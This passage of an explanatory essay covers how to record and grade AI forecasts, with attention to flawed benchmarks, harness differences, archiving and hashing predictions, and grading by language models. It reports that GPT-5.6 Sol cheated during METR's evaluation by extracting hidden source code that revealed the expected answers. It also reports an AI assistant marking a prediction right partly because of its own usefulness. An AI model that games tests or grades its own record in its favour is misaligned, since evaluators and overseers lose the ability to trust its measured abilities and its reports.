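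### Do the errors run one way?

The broader groups have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, as in Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU, the 2022 tournament and the expert panel. People who follow AI closely came closer but sometimes overestimated scores, as the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both did on SWE-bench Verified. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score by the end of the year was 37.2%.

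The pattern is different outside the benchmarks, where forecasters underestimated revenue (badly in the survey and slightly in *AI 2027*) but overestimated public concern, propaganda and the speed of building chip factories. A rule such as "expect more than the experts do" would have improved the 2022 forecasts of MATH but worsened the 2025 forecast of public concern.

The choice of questions may explain some of the underestimates. Organisers tend to pick benchmarks on which current models do badly, because there is little to forecast on a test that models have nearly mastered. Scores on these benchmarks have much more room to rise than to fall. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was clearly too high on only one benchmark, the one with the highest starting score. That is a single case, and flaws later found in some of these benchmarks make small differences hard to interpret.

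There are also fewer independent results than questions, because a few companies' models produced nearly all the results. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR's measurements of task length. He doesn't fault METR for this, but points out that repeated measurements by one group can share the same errors.

Few committed sceptics appear in these records, so the records can't show whether sceptics would have done worse. The group closest to them is the half of AI Digest respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers after 2030, and about four fifths of that group still expected it by 2040.

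## Keeping a record that others can judge later

Sceptics and optimists who took no part in the surveys and tournaments need only a text file to start their own record. The hard part is wording each entry so that a stranger, even one who dislikes the author, can grade it years later without asking what it meant.

### From a vague sentence to a complete entry

Suppose a sceptic wants to record her view that "AI agents will not be reliable soon". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Her claim could be about booking trains or running a power station, so she first specifies that she means ordinary office work on a computer.

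She then decides that she could stop checking an agent's work if it failed at most one task in 20. She therefore defines "reliable" as a success rate of at least 95%, and she sets the deadline for "soon" at the end of 2027.

She also needs a source to settle the question, and picks OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the computer-use test in the AI Digest survey. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, reports a score of 72.6% on it, at about 40 minutes per task. By coincidence, the best 2025 score on the original OSWorld was also 72.6%. If she wrote only "OSWorld", a later grader couldn't tell which test she meant.

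The test conditions belong in the entry too. Costa treats a score as the result of a model, a test version, a harness, a computing budget, a judge and a date, so changing any of them can change the score. The number of attempts also matters. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs, but 17% when success in either run counted.

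Finally, she writes down why she expects agents to fail, and what would show her explanation is wrong. She thinks they make small mistakes without noticing, and that these add up. If so, agents should do worse on long tasks than on short ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No AI agent that outsiders can buy or test will complete 95% or more of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 |
| Date written | 7 October 2026 |
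| Probability | 75% that the claim comes true |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027, counting results published by that day |
| Deciding source | The best score confirmed by the benchmark's maintainers or, if they confirm none, the best in a developer's own report |
| Version | The task set as it stood on 7 October 2026 |
| Harness | Any that the public can use, without hints for particular tasks |
| Budget | One attempt per task, at most two hours each, no human help |
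| Partial success | A best score of 85% or more, but below 95%, leaves the claim true with the note "close" |
| Reasons | Agents make small mistakes without noticing, and these add up over a long task |
| Result against her model | The best agent does about as well on the longest quarter of the tasks as on the shortest |

The last row lets a grader test her model of the technology separately from the outcome. An optimist could copy the entry, change 75% to 20%, and give his own reasons. The grader could then compare the two forecasts' scores directly.

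The entry covers less than the original sentence. An agent might pass this test and still be unreliable in a hospital, so she should write a separate entry if she has a view about hospitals.

### When the deciding source fails

Even a precise entry is hard to grade if the source chosen to settle it changes or turns out to be faulty. This happened to several well-known AI measurements in 2026, so an entry also needs fallback rules.

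**Faulty questions.** In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which many forecasters had used. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models couldn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never gave, and others checked for features it didn't mention.

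Those 82 problems are about 16% of the full set of 500. If they were all unsolvable, the highest honest score would have been about 84%, and the *AI 2027* forecast of 85% by mid-2025 could not have come true however good the models were. But OpenAI found that the models it tested could recite details of some problems or their solutions from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws were holding scores near 80%, partly because different models had between them solved 87% of the problems, but some of those solutions may have come from memory.

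OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that test too, so switching automatically to a successor is risky. If reviewers find serious flaws in more than a tenth of the tasks, a better fallback is to use the score on the tasks without known flaws. If nobody publishes such a score within six months of the deadline, the grader marks the entry undecidable.

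Epoch AI once estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 (42% in total), according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

A forecast written before June 2026 could now be graded on either of two tests, and there may be no simple way to convert scores between them. When Costa compared seven systems on two versions of METR's time-horizon test, a doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. It seems best to use the corrected version if the maintainers only repaired or removed faulty questions, because a model shouldn't lose points when the answer key is wrong. The grader can report the old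 score beside the new one. If the maintainers wrote a substantially new test, the grader should use the old version.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. Scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on computing effort, but effort made little difference with the other, where the lowest score was 96.7%.

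Both scores are valid, but for different purposes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use the features behind the higher score, so that score refutes a claim that no AI system could finish these games. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. If a claim doesn't name a harness, the grader can use the best publicly available one to judge claims about what AI can't do and the standard one to judge comparisons.

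METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
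| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A prediction that this model's horizon would be under 24 hours would be right under the standard rule and wrong under the other two. The standard rule is the best fallback, since METR adopted it before seeing these results. But if the evaluator calls its own measurement unreliable, the grader should wait for a better one, and mark the prediction undecidable if none arrives by a date fixed in the entry.

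A source can also stop measuring altogether. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question went unanswered. Sometimes nobody tests the strongest systems. The survey's final RE-Bench figure came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better. An author who writes "best score" should therefore say whether she means the best published score or the best that any existing system could have achieved, which is harder to check.

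### Proving when a prediction was made

For most public predictions, a copy in a web archive is enough to prove the date. The author should archive the entry on the day she writes it. The grader should archive the source that decides the outcome on the day of the verdict, because published scores can change within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra. At 2:23 p.m. the announcement listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and by 5:20 p.m. it listed 2%. According to TNW, the figure was later changed back to 4.2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate. A prediction that the rate would be below 3% would have been graded right or wrong depending on when the grader checked.

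Forums and social networks date posts themselves, so those dates are stronger evidence than a date on the author's own website. Many sites let people edit or delete posts, so an archived copy is still useful. Dates inside a file are weak evidence because the author's computer supplies them.

An author who can't publish a prediction yet, perhaps because it would reveal her employer's plans, can publish a hash of it instead. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text that matches. She posts the string somewhere that dates it and keeps the file unchanged. When she publishes the file, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. She should include some random characters in the text, or someone could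 discover a short prediction by trying every likely wording.

A hash doesn't show how many other predictions the author hashed. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. If she posts a hash for each set, one set will be entirely correct, and she can reveal that one and keep the rest secret.

She can reduce this suspicion by putting all her predictions for a year into one file, posting its hash in the same place every year and announcing in advance when she will open it. Readers should count a file that she doesn't open on time as a failure. They still can't rule out that she posted other hashes under another name, so publishing the prediction openly is better when possible.

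### Scorecards, questions, bets and trackers

Rodney Brooks published his dated predictions in January 2018 and has reviewed them in public every January since. The fixed schedule matters because people who choose when to review their predictions may wait for a good year. However, Brooks grades himself, and a prediction such as "not before 2030" doesn't show how confident he was.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, many people give probabilities for the same question, and the site decides the outcome by rules written in advance. This makes it possible to compare forecasters, but they can still misunderstand the rules. The AI Digest survey asked about annualised revenue, the current rate of revenue projected over a full year. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used that meaning, two clearly used total revenue for the year, and 22 left it unclear. Asking forecasters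 to state the quantity in their own words would reveal such mistakes.

To make a bet, two people who disagree must settle on a rule for deciding who wins, and each has a reason to object if the other's wording is vague. The odds also give some indication of their confidence. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 should think he has more than a 25% chance of winning, but he might put it at 26% or 90%. People also bet for publicity, and a forecaster who can't find an opponent ends up with no record.

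Third-party trackers can cover people who would never keep a record themselves. All-In Predictions (2025) tracks predictions by the hosts of a podcast. In February 2024 one of them, David Friedberg, said that in "a couple of months" people would remember how bad the language models of the time had been. The tracker marks this prediction as wrong. It usefully prints his exact words and links to the recording.

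"How bad" has no threshold, and the entry doesn't name the grader or state a grading rule, so another grader couldn't reproduce the verdict, though it may be right. The evidence includes the best MMLU score, which rose only from about 86.5% to 88.7%, but little improvement was still possible on that test. A tracker would be more useful if it sent its interpretation of a prediction to the speaker before the deadline and published any reply.

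### Language models as graders

A language model can search thousands of pages and apply the same rule to each prediction, but its grades depend heavily on the rule. In January 2026, the security specialist Miessler reviewed his own predictions in *Everything I've Said About AI Since 2016* (Miessler, 2026). His AI assistant collected the predictions and wrote most of the analysis. He made the final decisions, judging that 16 predictions had "held up", 17 were "tracking", and one was a "timeline miss".

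Readers objected that seven of the ten original grades meant some form of "right". In August, Daniel had the assistant, which he calls Kai Magnus, grade everything again on a stricter scale. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Magnus, 2026) lists 9 predictions as right, 13 as mostly right, 4 as wrong and 18 as still open, plus 8 statements that nobody could grade. Of the 26 settled predictions, 35% were right, or 85% if "mostly right" counts.

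The new scale changed, for example, the grade for Miessler's December 2022 claim that AI was about to replace something like 80% of knowledge work. The first review counted the claim as having held up, partly because 75% of knowledge workers used AI. The second marked it open, because using AI is not the same as losing a job to it.

Readers had also noticed that the first review credited his 2016 book with foreseeing products that already existed, such as the dating app Tinder. A later automated check found a statistic with no traceable source and another that combined two unrelated numbers. So models can catch some errors in a model's draft, but people found the most basic ones. At least one grade still needs a human check, because the assistant marked as right the prediction that digital assistants would understand their users' preferences and moods, partly because of its own usefulness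 to Miessler.

To check a model's grades, people could grade a random sample of the predictions without seeing the model's marks, open every source it cites for them, and publish how often their grades matched the model's. They should sample both grades that favour the forecaster and grades that don't, since a model may err in either direction.

A language model whose training ended in 2023 could estimate how likely a 2024 event had looked without hindsight bias, but only if no later knowledge leaks into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which it does.

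When a test includes only questions that have already been resolved, that choice can reveal the answer. Suppose a test run in 2025 includes the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another had a similar flaw.

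Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and limited results to pages from before 2020, the results were about American politics, although the date became politically important only in 2021. Stated training dates are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated training cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting that November after it was told that its knowledge ran to November. The researchers accept that it might have guessed the date from earlier news.

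It is safer to use a model released before the event, give it saved documents instead of live search, and include only questions for which any possible answer could already have been confirmed. Human graders also need saved documents, because a search today for articles about AI from 2021 may put the ones that later proved important at the top.

### Why vague claims spread, and what editors and employers can ask for

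Readers can later judge a prediction that gives a date and a probability, but not a vague one such as "this will end badly." Zitron gave fewer dates after his early dated predictions failed. Precise claims also need caveats, which are easy to leave out. TNW reports that people widely shared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which was still a huge improvement. TNW admits that it made the same mistake in its own coverage.

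Even a contest with a good scoring rule can reward false confidence if only the winner gets attention. Paleka and colleagues give the example of political questions that all depend on an election either side could win. With ten such questions, an honest forecaster who answers 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty scores either 0 or 1. The gambler does worse on average, but half the time he gets a perfect score.

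When a columnist makes a prediction, editors could ask her for a date, a probability and the result that would change her mind, and print these below the article. They could also put the deadline in the newsroom's calendar, so that someone checks the claim even if interest in it has faded. An article that cites a benchmark score should give the version and the harness. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI, quoted by TNW, suggests that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

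An employer who hires analysts for their foresight could ask to see every prediction they made in a given period, including the failures. He should choose some of the questions himself, so that the analysts can't fill their records with easy ones. He also has to tolerate misses, since even a well-calibrated analyst will have some. If he punishes each miss, his analysts will learn to predict only what is nearly certain.
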